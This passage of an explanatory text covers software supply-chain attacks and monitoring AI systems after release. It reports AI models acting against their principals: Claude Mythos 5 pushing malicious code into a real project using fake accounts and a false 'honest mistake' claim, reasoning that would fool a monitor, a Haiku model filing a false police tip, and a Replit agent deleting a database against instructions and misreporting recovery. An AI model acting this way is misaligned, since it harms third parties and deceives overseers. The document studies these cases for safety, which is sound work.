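2. The same person adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it builds a new compiler.
3. After building this compiler once, the person deletes both changes from its source.

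All the source code is now clean, yet every new compiler still carries the changes and adds the password to the login program. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code unless they created all of it themselves. Almost nobody can do that, so software security relies on checks that limit how many people and machines a user has to trust.

### Signatures and records of origin

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the hash with a secret key. Users check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe or that the right person has the key. SolarWinds signed its own tampered updates. In the email discussion of Freund's XZ discovery, Liguori (2024) warned that even older releases were suspect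 because the attacker clearly had access to the signing key.

A provenance record lists the version of the source a file was built from, the system that built it and the time of the build. Ideally the build system signs the record, so a developer can't invent one afterwards. A user who insists on a record from a project's usual build system will reject a version that a thief uploads with a stolen password, which is how the npm attacker published. But a record would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because it would have correctly named the source and the build system.

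### Comparing two builds

Tampering during a build is easier to detect if two parties build the same source separately. For example, a university could build a project's source on its own machines and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the official update.

If the university's hash starts with 91c2, the two files differ. Provided the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file, something has interfered with one of the builds. A third build would probably show which one. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different login credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to go unnoticed.

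If the university also gets 7f3a, an attacker cannot have tampered with only one of the builds. The match says nothing about the source, however. A backdoor in the source goes into both builds, and the hashes match just as they would for clean source:

P(match | malicious source) = P(match | clean source)

Two distributions that built XZ from the same release files, with the same tools and settings, would have produced identical programs with or without the backdoor, so a match between them has a likelihood ratio of 1. Comparing the release files with the public repository would have shown a difference, but it would not have stood out because many legitimate projects add automatically generated files to their releases.

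Comparing builds also requires preparation. Many builds record the time they ran or handle files in an unpredictable order, so two builds of the same source may differ even if nobody tampered with either. Developers have to remove these variations before a mismatch is good evidence of tampering.

Even then, both parties might be using a compiler like Thompson's. David Wheeler worked out a test for this in the 2000s. The tester builds the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, which produces a new compiler that should behave like the suspect one but have different machine code. The tester then uses the new compiler to build the same source. If the suspect compiler was built from that source without hidden changes, this second result should be identical to it. A hidden change would show up as a mismatch, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same change.

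### Component lists and public logs

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, lists the outside software in a program. It does not show whether any of that software is safe. It is useful after a discovery such as the XZ backdoor, when an organization needs to know quickly whether it runs the affected version. Prescription records play a roughly similar role in drug safety. A component list would not have included the SolarWinds backdoor, because the company didn't know the backdoor was there.

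A transparency log is a public record of published files or signatures, designed so that nobody can secretly rewrite it. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. Changing an old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who had saved an earlier final hash could detect the alteration. Checking that a file is among n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a log with a billion entries.

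A log makes it hard for an attacker to send a tampered file to one victim while everyone else gets the clean version, because the victim's software can refuse any file that is not in the public record. Developers can also see whether anyone has published something in their name, but only if they check the log. A log doesn't check whether files are harmful, so it would have recorded every tampered Orion update.

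### Waiting before an update

Some teams install a new version only after it has been public for several days. The package tool pnpm added a setting for this in September 2025. A waiting period works when somebody else discovers the problem first. A seven-day wait would have protected users from the npm attack, which lasted about two hours, but not from the XZ and SolarWinds attacks, which went undetected for five weeks and eight months.

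Waiting also delays repairs. If a new version fixes a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, a team that waits seven days stays exposed for that week. The team could exempt urgent fixes, but an attacker could then label a malicious version as urgent. If everyone waits, problems in the new version may also go unnoticed because nobody is using it. Automated scanners reduce that risk by examining packages as soon as they appear, but they would probably have missed XZ, which Freund found because he was running a pre-release system.

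### Models without readable source

AI models raise the same problems in a harder form. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces. A developer can sign the weights file so that users can confirm they have the version the developer released. But nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. The nearest equivalent to a model's source code is its training data and the program that trained it.

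Comparing independent builds is rarely practical for large models. A second training run could cost many millions of dollars, and small differences in how chips round and add numbers would usually produce different weights even from the same data. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a partial substitute in which the developer saves copies of the model during training and an inspector reruns selected stretches to check whether each saved copy leads to the next. This could show that the developer used the declared data, but not that the data were good.

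Someone who slips harmful examples into training data may be able to make a model misbehave only in particular situations, which ordinary tests can miss. A provenance record can at least show where each part of the data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. If a source later proves unreliable, the developer can find which models were trained on it and which products use those models.

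### Claude Mythos 5 and a real project

AI agents can also attack the supply chain themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

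Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of its 43 runs. *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny, draws on Anthropic's analysis to describe the worst of the nine. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, expecting a machine in the exercise to download it. The project's developers were not involved in the test.

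An outside developer ran other code from Mythos 5 in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then created another fake account to vouch for its change. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model also called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. A maintainer refused the change, and the run ended when the model reached its text limit. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

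Human review worked here, but the outside developer had run the code in isolation, which can give stronger evidence of what it does than reading the proposed change. The institute says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its staff learned of the attack only when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data come from. Anthropic disclosed in September that, in a separate test, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software.

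Both organizations later replayed the attack without real internet access. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. This fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real.

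The institute's replays started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its work to include up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay that included all 16, although it usually acknowledged when asked separately that the attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack was far more effective, but the model still continued in 3 of 25 replays. The two sets of replays suggest that a warning about harm works best before the agent has committed to a plan.

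The model's reasoning was also a poor guide for anyone monitoring it. When researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It also argued circularly that the target must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable. All the invalid reasons the researchers found favored a simulated target, which would have made the attack acceptable. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in another incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. An agent's reasoning can therefore hide harm from a reviewer who reads it, even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone.

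Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and three newer Anthropic models in 1% or less. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were being tested, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but the institute says it can't separate better behaviour from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

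UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. An agent without access to a public code repository cannot submit malicious code to it, whatever it believes about the maintainer.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Most weaknesses in software are accidents, and AI has become very good at finding them. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase.

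Repairs are not keeping up with reports of flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In November, the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4%, though the ledger may not include every repair.

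Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but maintainers have to read the reports to judge which flaws matter. In many open-source projects, the same few volunteers read these reports and review proposed changes. As their backlog grows, they have less time to examine a stranger's code and are more tempted to accept help from someone like Jia Tan.

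## Monitoring AI systems after release

Some harmful behaviour will get past every check before release, so someone has to look for its effects afterwards. In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* for this work in health care, after pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harm. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) carries over five practices from drug monitoring: studies after approval, case reports that anyone can file, a shared vocabulary for combining reports from different hospitals, tests of whether the system caused the harm, and published lists of known adverse effects.

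### A case with complete records

Suppose a health insurer runs a chatbot that advises members whether a symptom needs a doctor. The insurer stores each conversation with the member's number and the version of the model, and its claims records show who later went to hospital. Under the old version, 1 in 2,000 members who asked about stomach pain went into hospital with a burst appendix within a week. The insurer then releases a new version, and 40,000 members ask it about stomach pain in two months. At the old rate, the insurer would expect 20 burst appendixes, but it counts 36. If the new version were no worse, a count that high would occur less than once in 1,000 such periods.

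A reviewer would probably have approved all the conversations, since "rest and drink water" is good advice for most stomach aches. The count is only a signal, so the insurer's staff run the 36 conversations through both versions. The old version recommends same-day care in 30 of them and the new version in 17. They also need to run a random sample of other conversations, because the new version was most likely to have failed in those 36. If the gap remains, the insurer can restore the old version the same afternoon. Keeping the new version would make sense only if its benefits outweighed 16 burst appendixes for every 40,000 questions.

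The insurer knows who used which version, what happened to them and what would have happened otherwise. Most AI companies know much less.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug's formula stays the same for years, while a developer may change a chatbot every few weeks, sometimes without telling anyone outside the company. Suppose one version doubles the rate of a rare harm, but researchers who don't know the version dates pool it with three versions that don't affect the rate and were in use for the same length of time. They will see a 25% increase instead of a doubling, and will need about twelve times as many records to detect it as they would need to detect the doubling.

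One model also has thousands of uses. The same chatbot drafts contracts, explains blood tests and comforts grieving people, and a harm in one of these uses does not show up in an average over all of them. Drugs are easier to monitor because each has a short list of approved purposes, so researchers can guess which organs to watch.

Many users are anonymous, have several accounts, or share one, so developers often have no equivalent of a prescription record. Most outcomes also happen outside the AI system. For example, a user who follows bad advice about a tax return hears about the mistake from the tax office a year later, and the developer never finds out.

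Universal adoption may be the hardest problem. Researchers could compare people on Vioxx with people who had never taken it. But to study whether chatbots make students worse at writing, they will soon struggle to find students who don't use them, and those students will be unusual in other ways.

### Logs, replay and rollback

In other respects, AI is easier to monitor than a drug. A developer can log every word that goes in and out of a system it hosts, while a pharmacy doesn't know whether a patient took a drug it dispensed.

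Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large a monitoring effort can be. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

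The first scan missed the fourth incident because it didn't cover the right files, and any log search can fail this way. The final reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the models it was checking.

An AI developer can also use logs to rerun the same conversation many times with one detail altered, to test whether that detail mattered, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5's attacks. Doctors sometimes run a similar test by stopping a drug and then giving it again to see whether it caused a reaction, but the patient has changed in the meantime. Balendran and colleagues also suggest removing or replacing one component at a time, since the fault in a hospital system may lie in the scanner or the software that prepares the images.

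Rolling back a hosted AI model is much faster than recalling a drug. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas drug withdrawals have typically taken years. But a developer cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded, and it usually has no logs of how they use it.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Complete logs don't help until somebody reads them. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model had been making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating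 accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms.

Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. It had gone to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached a detective. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, a delay the police called unacceptable.

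Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip, and for the first 72 of those days it hadn't noticed anything. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would therefore have made little difference. A human reviewer who could block the tip might have made a large difference, because the harm was visible in advance. It went unnoticed because nobody read the form. Anyone who had would have known that a language model hadn't seen a suspect in the street.

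Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases, including models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw or bypassed a fee to access data. The company judges that all of them had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for this tip, though its impact was limited partly because it went to a spam folder.

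### Incident reports

Incident reports work best when the harm is sudden and somebody suspects the system. They can reveal some hindsight-only harms, since a few strange cases may be enough to expose a new kind of failure. They can also reveal some concealed harms, when a victim or an employee comes across the evidence. Reports are poor at finding statistical, diffuse and slow harms because people rarely suspect the system of causing them, just as doctors rarely reported heart attacks as side effects of Vioxx.

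In Britain, people can already report concerns about medical software through the Yellow Card scheme, which is also used for drugs. *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, guidance from the MHRA, the country's medicines regulator, encourages anyone with such concerns to do so. Balendran and colleagues want reports to include the model's version, which is needed to replay the case, as well as the hardware, the data preparation steps, the working conditions and the sequence of events.

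American experience suggests that most incident reports don't concern the most important problems. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, cites a study of AI device events reported to the FDA. Most were technical faults, but problems with how people used the device were four times as likely to harm a patient. Price adds that worse performance for one group of patients doesn't fit the reporting system at all.

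Public databases of AI incidents also can't be used to calculate incident rates. One had collected 10,196 incidents and hazards since 2014 when Balendran and colleagues wrote, but nobody knows how many uses those came from. Analysts could borrow disproportionality analysis from drug safety, though publicity would distort it in the same way.

### Drift and outcome checks

A model can get worse after release, even if nobody alters it, because the conditions it is used in change. The MHRA distinguishes two forms of this drift. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example because the local population has aged. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different, for example because a new variant of Covid-19 causes different symptoms. Price mentions that systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, became much less accurate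 in 2020, when the pandemic changed who was in hospital.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a hospital should test separately for changed data and for lost accuracy. This is sensible because either can occur alone. If a clinic starts to see older patients but the model reads their scans equally well, an alarm for changed data is a false alarm. Accuracy may also fall sharply while the inputs look the same, for example if a laboratory changes how it defines a positive result.

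Staff can check for changes in the data the same day, but they can't measure a loss of accuracy until they know the outcomes. *Validation is not enough* (2026) compares hospital systems already in use and finds that a confirmed sepsis diagnosis typically arrives days to weeks after the prediction. In the meantime, staff can track how often the system raises an alert, how much data is missing and how quickly clinicians respond.

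Even recorded outcomes can mislead, because acting on an alert can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis if untreated, and doctors act on the alerts and prevent 30 of those cases. The records then show sepsis in only 30 of the 100 patients, so the other 70 alerts all look like false alarms. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it will train the model not to flag patients it was right to flag. Banks have nearly the same problem with blocked payments, but they can let a random few through to check whether they were fraudulent, while a hospital can't withhold treatment from a random few patients.

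Checking outcomes is the natural way to find statistical harms, provided the hospital also breaks the results down by group. But the hospital often has nothing to compare those results with. According to a study that Price cites, of 903 AI devices the FDA had authorized by August 2024, performance by sex had been reported for fewer than a third, and performance by race for hardly any.

### The programme at Stanford

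Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review cited by Dolin and colleagues. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of shared monitoring between hospitals, describes current practice in radiology as often manual, reactive and ad hoc.

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, has gone further. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that it uses for both conventional prediction models and generative AI. Staff monitor three things:

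- *System integrity*: whether the software is running without errors, and whether a change elsewhere in the hospital's computers has affected it.
- *Performance*: whether its output is still accurate as medical practice and patients change.
- *Impact*: whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

Impact monitoring matters because a system can pass the other two checks and still be useless, as when an accurate warning arrives after the doctor has acted. Impact monitoring is also the check most likely to catch a slow harm, but only if someone has chosen to measure the right thing. The planning program that left cancer specialists feeling out of practice would have passed all three checks if "benefit" had been defined as faster planning.

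For each system, the plan specifies what to measure, when to review the measurements, who must act and what they must do, which may include updating or retiring the system. Deciding this in advance is probably the framework's most useful feature, because people can otherwise fail to act on a surprising result, as the SEC did in the Madoff case.

Keyes and colleagues offer a template and practical examples, but they do not test whether patients do better when the AI is monitored. They acknowledge that the work may cost too much for poorer hospitals, and that departments disagree about what success means. Other programmes are also young. The radiology team in *State of the AI* (2026) began building its own algorithms for clinical use in 2019, but started monitoring them in earnest only in the spring of 2024.

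### Reading conversations without reading them

A chatbot developer can look for harms in its users' conversations, but reading them by hand would be slow and intrusive. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that uses AI models to do most of the reading. One model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title. The tool discards groups with too few users, and analysts see only the remaining groups.

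The largest published search for subtle harm with this kind of method is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic. They looked at about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A model rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's view of reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user into actions that didn't reflect those values. The model rated this potential as severe for views of reality in about 1 conversation in 1,300, for value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 and for actions in about 1 in 6,000. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote messages to partners that users apparently sent word for word.

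Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and had risen over time. Users also rated conversations with this potential higher than others, much as they had liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

A rate of one in 1,300 means about 1,150 conversations in the sample, with a margin of error from chance of around 6%. Mistakes by the rating model could matter far more. If it wrongly flagged 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,150 would be false alarms. The researchers also measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. They could see what Claude wrote but usually not what the user did next, and they had no comparison with people who had talked to a friend or to nobody.

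In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which at 800 million users is 560,000 people. Many people have such symptoms whether or not they use ChatGPT, so the figure cannot show whether ChatGPT made the symptoms more or less common.

Conversation analysis is good at finding diffuse harms that leave a trace in the text, such as slightly too much flattery in millions of replies. It can find some statistical harms if analysts compare similar requests from different groups. It can't measure slow harms if analysts treat each conversation separately.

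### Holdout groups

When almost everyone uses a system, a developer can create an unexposed group, called a holdout group, by withholding the system from people chosen at random. A holdout differs from an ordinary A/B test mainly in that it lasts longer. If OpenAI had kept some users on the old version of GPT-4o for a year, it could have compared how they and the users who got the update were doing at the end of that year.

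Running an experiment for longer can change its result. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov showed this at Pandora, an internet radio service, by assigning almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising for 21 months. More advertising drove listeners away, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. No listener quits over one extra advertisement, so the effect built up gradually, as slow harms do.

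Large companies could detect very small effects. Suppose a company with 500 million users withholds a new feature from 1% of them, and 1% of that group suffers some bad outcome in a year. By the usual sample-size reasoning, the company could reliably detect a rise to about 1.0125% among everyone else. A harm just too small to detect would still affect about 60,000 people.

In practice the comparison would understate the product's effect, because people in the holdout group may use a rival's product instead. If 60% of them do and the rival's product has the same effect, the measured difference shrinks to 40% of its true size, and the company needs about six times as many people to detect it. Fewer people will switch if the company holds back one feature, such as memory of past conversations or a warmer personality, rather than the whole product.

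Holdout groups suit statistical and slow harms. They also suit harms recognized only in hindsight, because when researchers learn of a new outcome to check, they can go back and compare people who had the system with those who didn't. Holdout groups fail when the harm spreads beyond the system's users. If landlords who use pricing software push up rents across a city, tenants in a randomly chosen building without it pay more too. Researchers can hold out whole cities or schools instead, but there are far fewer of those than individual users. Holdout groups also can't reveal effects on outcomes that nobody measures.

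### User panels

To track outcomes, a company or university can recruit a panel of people who agree to answer questions every few months for several years, and perhaps to share their conversations and school or health records. Researchers can follow panel members who use several companies' products, which they can't do with any single company's logs. A panel is the best way to detect slow harms such as loneliness or loss of skill.

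Studies that follow users over time have difficulty keeping their participants. Zhang and colleagues reached only 37% of their Character.AI users again after a year. To detect a difference in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations, a study needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups at the end. At that rate of loss, it would have to recruit about 17,000 people per group. The people who drop out may also be the ones the system has harmed.

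A panel alone also can't show whether differences between users come from the AI system's effects or from who chose to use it. Recruiting the panel from both groups in a randomized holdout experiment would solve that. No major chatbot developer seems to have published such a study lasting a year or more.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents are new, and most of them are about single events.

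| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | With the rules for high-risk systems, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with the most powerful models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
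| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| FDA device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions that a medical device may have caused | 30 days for manufacturers; 10 working days for hospitals | In force |

California's definition is the narrowest. A critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident" that involves weapons, autonomous crime or escape from control. Heart attacks caused by a chatbot across many separate conversations would not qualify, even if there were as many as Vioxx caused, and neither would the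 false tip to the police.

European law goes further. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and any breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, whether the system caused them directly or indirectly. The last category could cover a hiring tool with a two-point gap between groups, even though no single rejection counts as an incident. "Widespread infringement", which means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states, could cover some diffuse harms. But the reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and most companion chatbots and billing agents are not high-risk. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents.

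Deadlines also start only when the company knows of an incident. Article 72 therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. This is the closest these laws come to active surveillance, and it matters more than Article 73 for harms that involve no distinct event. Its effect will depend on what the plans measure. A provider that tracks only accuracy could comply and still miss a loss of skill among users.

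In the US, the FDA had authorized more than 1,350 AI devices by January 2026, but it generally learns of harm through reports of individual events, and many AI products used in medicine fall outside its definition of a device. By contrast, SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This count is crude, but it covers a population of users and doesn't depend on anyone deciding that an incident has taken place.

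### Privacy and self-interest

Better monitoring usually requires keeping more data about people for longer. To detect a slow harm, an analyst has to connect one person's conversations over months or years, and that record may be more revealing than a diary. Some business customers avoid this privacy risk by insisting that the developer keep no logs, which also leaves the developer without records to monitor.

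Privacy safeguards make some harms harder to detect. If a tool like Clio hides every group of fewer than 100 conversations, it will miss a new danger that appears in only 40. In *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, Scaldaferri, Puca and colleagues (2026) describe a similar conflict in European law, where the duty to collect as little data as possible can prevent a hospital from testing whether a model works equally well for everyone. One option is to run the analysis at each hospital and collect only totals, though they warn that this moves the privacy risk without removing it. For chatbots, a reasonable compromise is to study everyone's conversations only in groups, and to follow individuals over time only if they have joined a panel.

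Self-interest is harder to design around. The developer chooses which harms to look for, how hard to look and what to publish, and a company that searches thoroughly will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't search. In October, Anthropic drew criticism for a false tip that nobody outside the company would otherwise have discovered. A rival that had the same problem but didn't search for it would have drawn less criticism.

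Developers could reduce the conflict by announcing in advance which outcomes they will track and what result would make them withdraw a system, so that they can't adjust the threshold after seeing the data. Outsiders also need access to the records. Anthropic's own search missed its fourth hacking incident, which the company found later while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

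## Limiting harm before anyone has recognized it

Monitoring can detect a harm only after it has started to show, and by then many more people may be using the system. Other measures limit the damage even when nobody knows what the danger is, mainly by restricting how many people a system reaches and what it can do to them.

### Exposure arithmetic

Latency is the time between an exposure and the first observable harm from it. Once the harm shows, somebody still has to detect the pattern and the developer has to react. If T is the total of these three periods, the harm done before the response is roughly

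harm = h × N

where h is the share of users the system harms and N is the number of people who have used it by time T. If it starts with N₀ users and the total doubles every d months, then

N = N₀ × 2^(T/d)

Suppose a chatbot starts with 10,000 users and harms 1 in 1,000 of them, always twelve months after they first use it. Detecting the harm takes another three months, and responding to it takes three more.

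| Time since launch | Total users if use doubles every 3 months | Total users if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 months (first harms appear) | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| 18 months (developer withdraws the chatbot) | 640,000 | 28,000 |

By the time the first users show harm, the number of people who have used the fast-growing chatbot has grown 16-fold, while the number who have used the slow-growing one has only doubled. If withdrawing a chatbot comes too late to help people who have already used it, the fast-growing one will harm about 640 people and the slow-growing one 28. Only about 40 of the 640 harms will have appeared by the time of withdrawal.

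Detecting the pattern three months sooner would halve the harm from the fast-growing chatbot but cut the harm from the slow-growing one by only a sixth. Faster growth makes good monitoring more valuable, but monitoring can't remove the twelve months of latency. According to PreventionWeb's summary of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, people now adopt new technologies so quickly that risks may spread before society can recognize and respond to them.

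### Staged release, caps and waiting periods

Staged release means giving a system to a small group first and widening access as evidence accumulates. A stage can't reveal a harm that takes longer to appear than the stage lasts. If a developer gives the imaginary chatbot to 1% of its customers for two weeks, then to 10% for two weeks, and then to everyone, both early stages will look safe. OpenAI's rollout of the flattering GPT-4o update took only two days.

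A useful stage also has to include enough users to detect a rare harm. By the rule of three, if the developer finds no cases among 30,000 users, a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unlikely, provided that the developer follows them all for longer than the latency and would recognize a case. If the chatbot harms 1 in 1,000 users, a stage of that size would harm about 30 people instead of 640. The drawback is that everyone else waits more than a year for any benefit from the chatbot.

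Capping growth is a compromise. If the developer lets use double no more than once per latency period, at most twice as many people will have used the system by the time the first group of users shows harm. But nobody knows the latency of an unrecognized harm, so the developer has to guess it from similar products.

A well-known example of staged release is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI published in four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. During that time, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse such as automated propaganda. Nine months was long enough to notice a flood of fake articles, if there had been one, but not to detect a gradual change in how people write. Because each version's weights were public, OpenAI could not have recalled a version after releasing it, though it could have delayed the next one.

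A cap can limit how much each person uses a system, which suits harms that develop slowly. In late 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours a day of open-ended conversation with its characters, then ended these conversations for them entirely. Such a limit helps only if the harm depends on the amount of use.

A waiting period produces evidence only if people use the system during it, so a small release followed by a wait provides more evidence than a ban of the same length. But a small release can't reveal harms that require widespread use, however long it lasts. For example, landlords who own 1% of a city's homes could hardly raise its rents by sharing pricing software, so a trial of that size would probably find no harm.

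### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

Narrow permissions limit the damage a system can do, whether the cause is a bug, an attacker's instructions or a flaw that nobody has thought of. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Anthropic reported that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting within those limits. Fewer prompts also reduce the fatigue that makes people who approve actions unreliable.

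An agent can still do harm within its permissions, such as by writing faulty code in a folder it is allowed to edit. Permissions also do little to limit harm from a chatbot that only produces text, because it is the user who acts on that text.

Being able to undo an AI's actions limits how long a harm lasts. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before it edits files, so a user can return to an earlier version. The checkpoints don't cover changes made by commands the agent runs, or anything it has sent to another computer. A case from July 2025 shows why people should test in advance whether they can undo an agent's changes. An agent made by the software company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, against his instructions, and then told him that the data could not be restored. The restore function did work. Replit later began separating the databases its agent uses for development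 from the ones that customers' live products use.

Harm is also harder to reverse the longer it goes unnoticed. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers after 90 days that an agent has been corrupting its accounts, every backup will contain the corrupted figures. When an action affects people, there may be no backup to restore. For example, a hospital can return to last year's software in an afternoon, but doctors who have lost a skill will take longer to regain it.

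### Diverse systems

Suppose 10 million people use one AI system, and it has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If they are instead split evenly among ten systems, each with an independent 5% chance of such a flaw, the expected number of people affected is still 500,000. The chance that somebody is affected rises from 5% to about 40%, but the chance that everybody is affected falls to almost zero. Using several systems also makes a flaw easier to find, because users of the other systems serve as a comparison group.

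Microsoft added Anthropic's models to its Copilot assistant in September 2025, alongside OpenAI's. Its motives were presumably commercial, but the change gave customers an alternative if one developer's model proved faulty.

Real AI systems are far from independent, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Buying from a second supplier therefore gives less protection than it would if the systems failed independently, and the comparison group will not reveal any flaw that all the systems share.

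### Agents that ask for help

A human blocker sees every action, but an agent could ask a person only when it meets something unfamiliar. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this can be safe for an agent that learns while it operates and cannot undo its worst mistakes.

At each step t, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a person, called the mentor, what to do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened already. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs:

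μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

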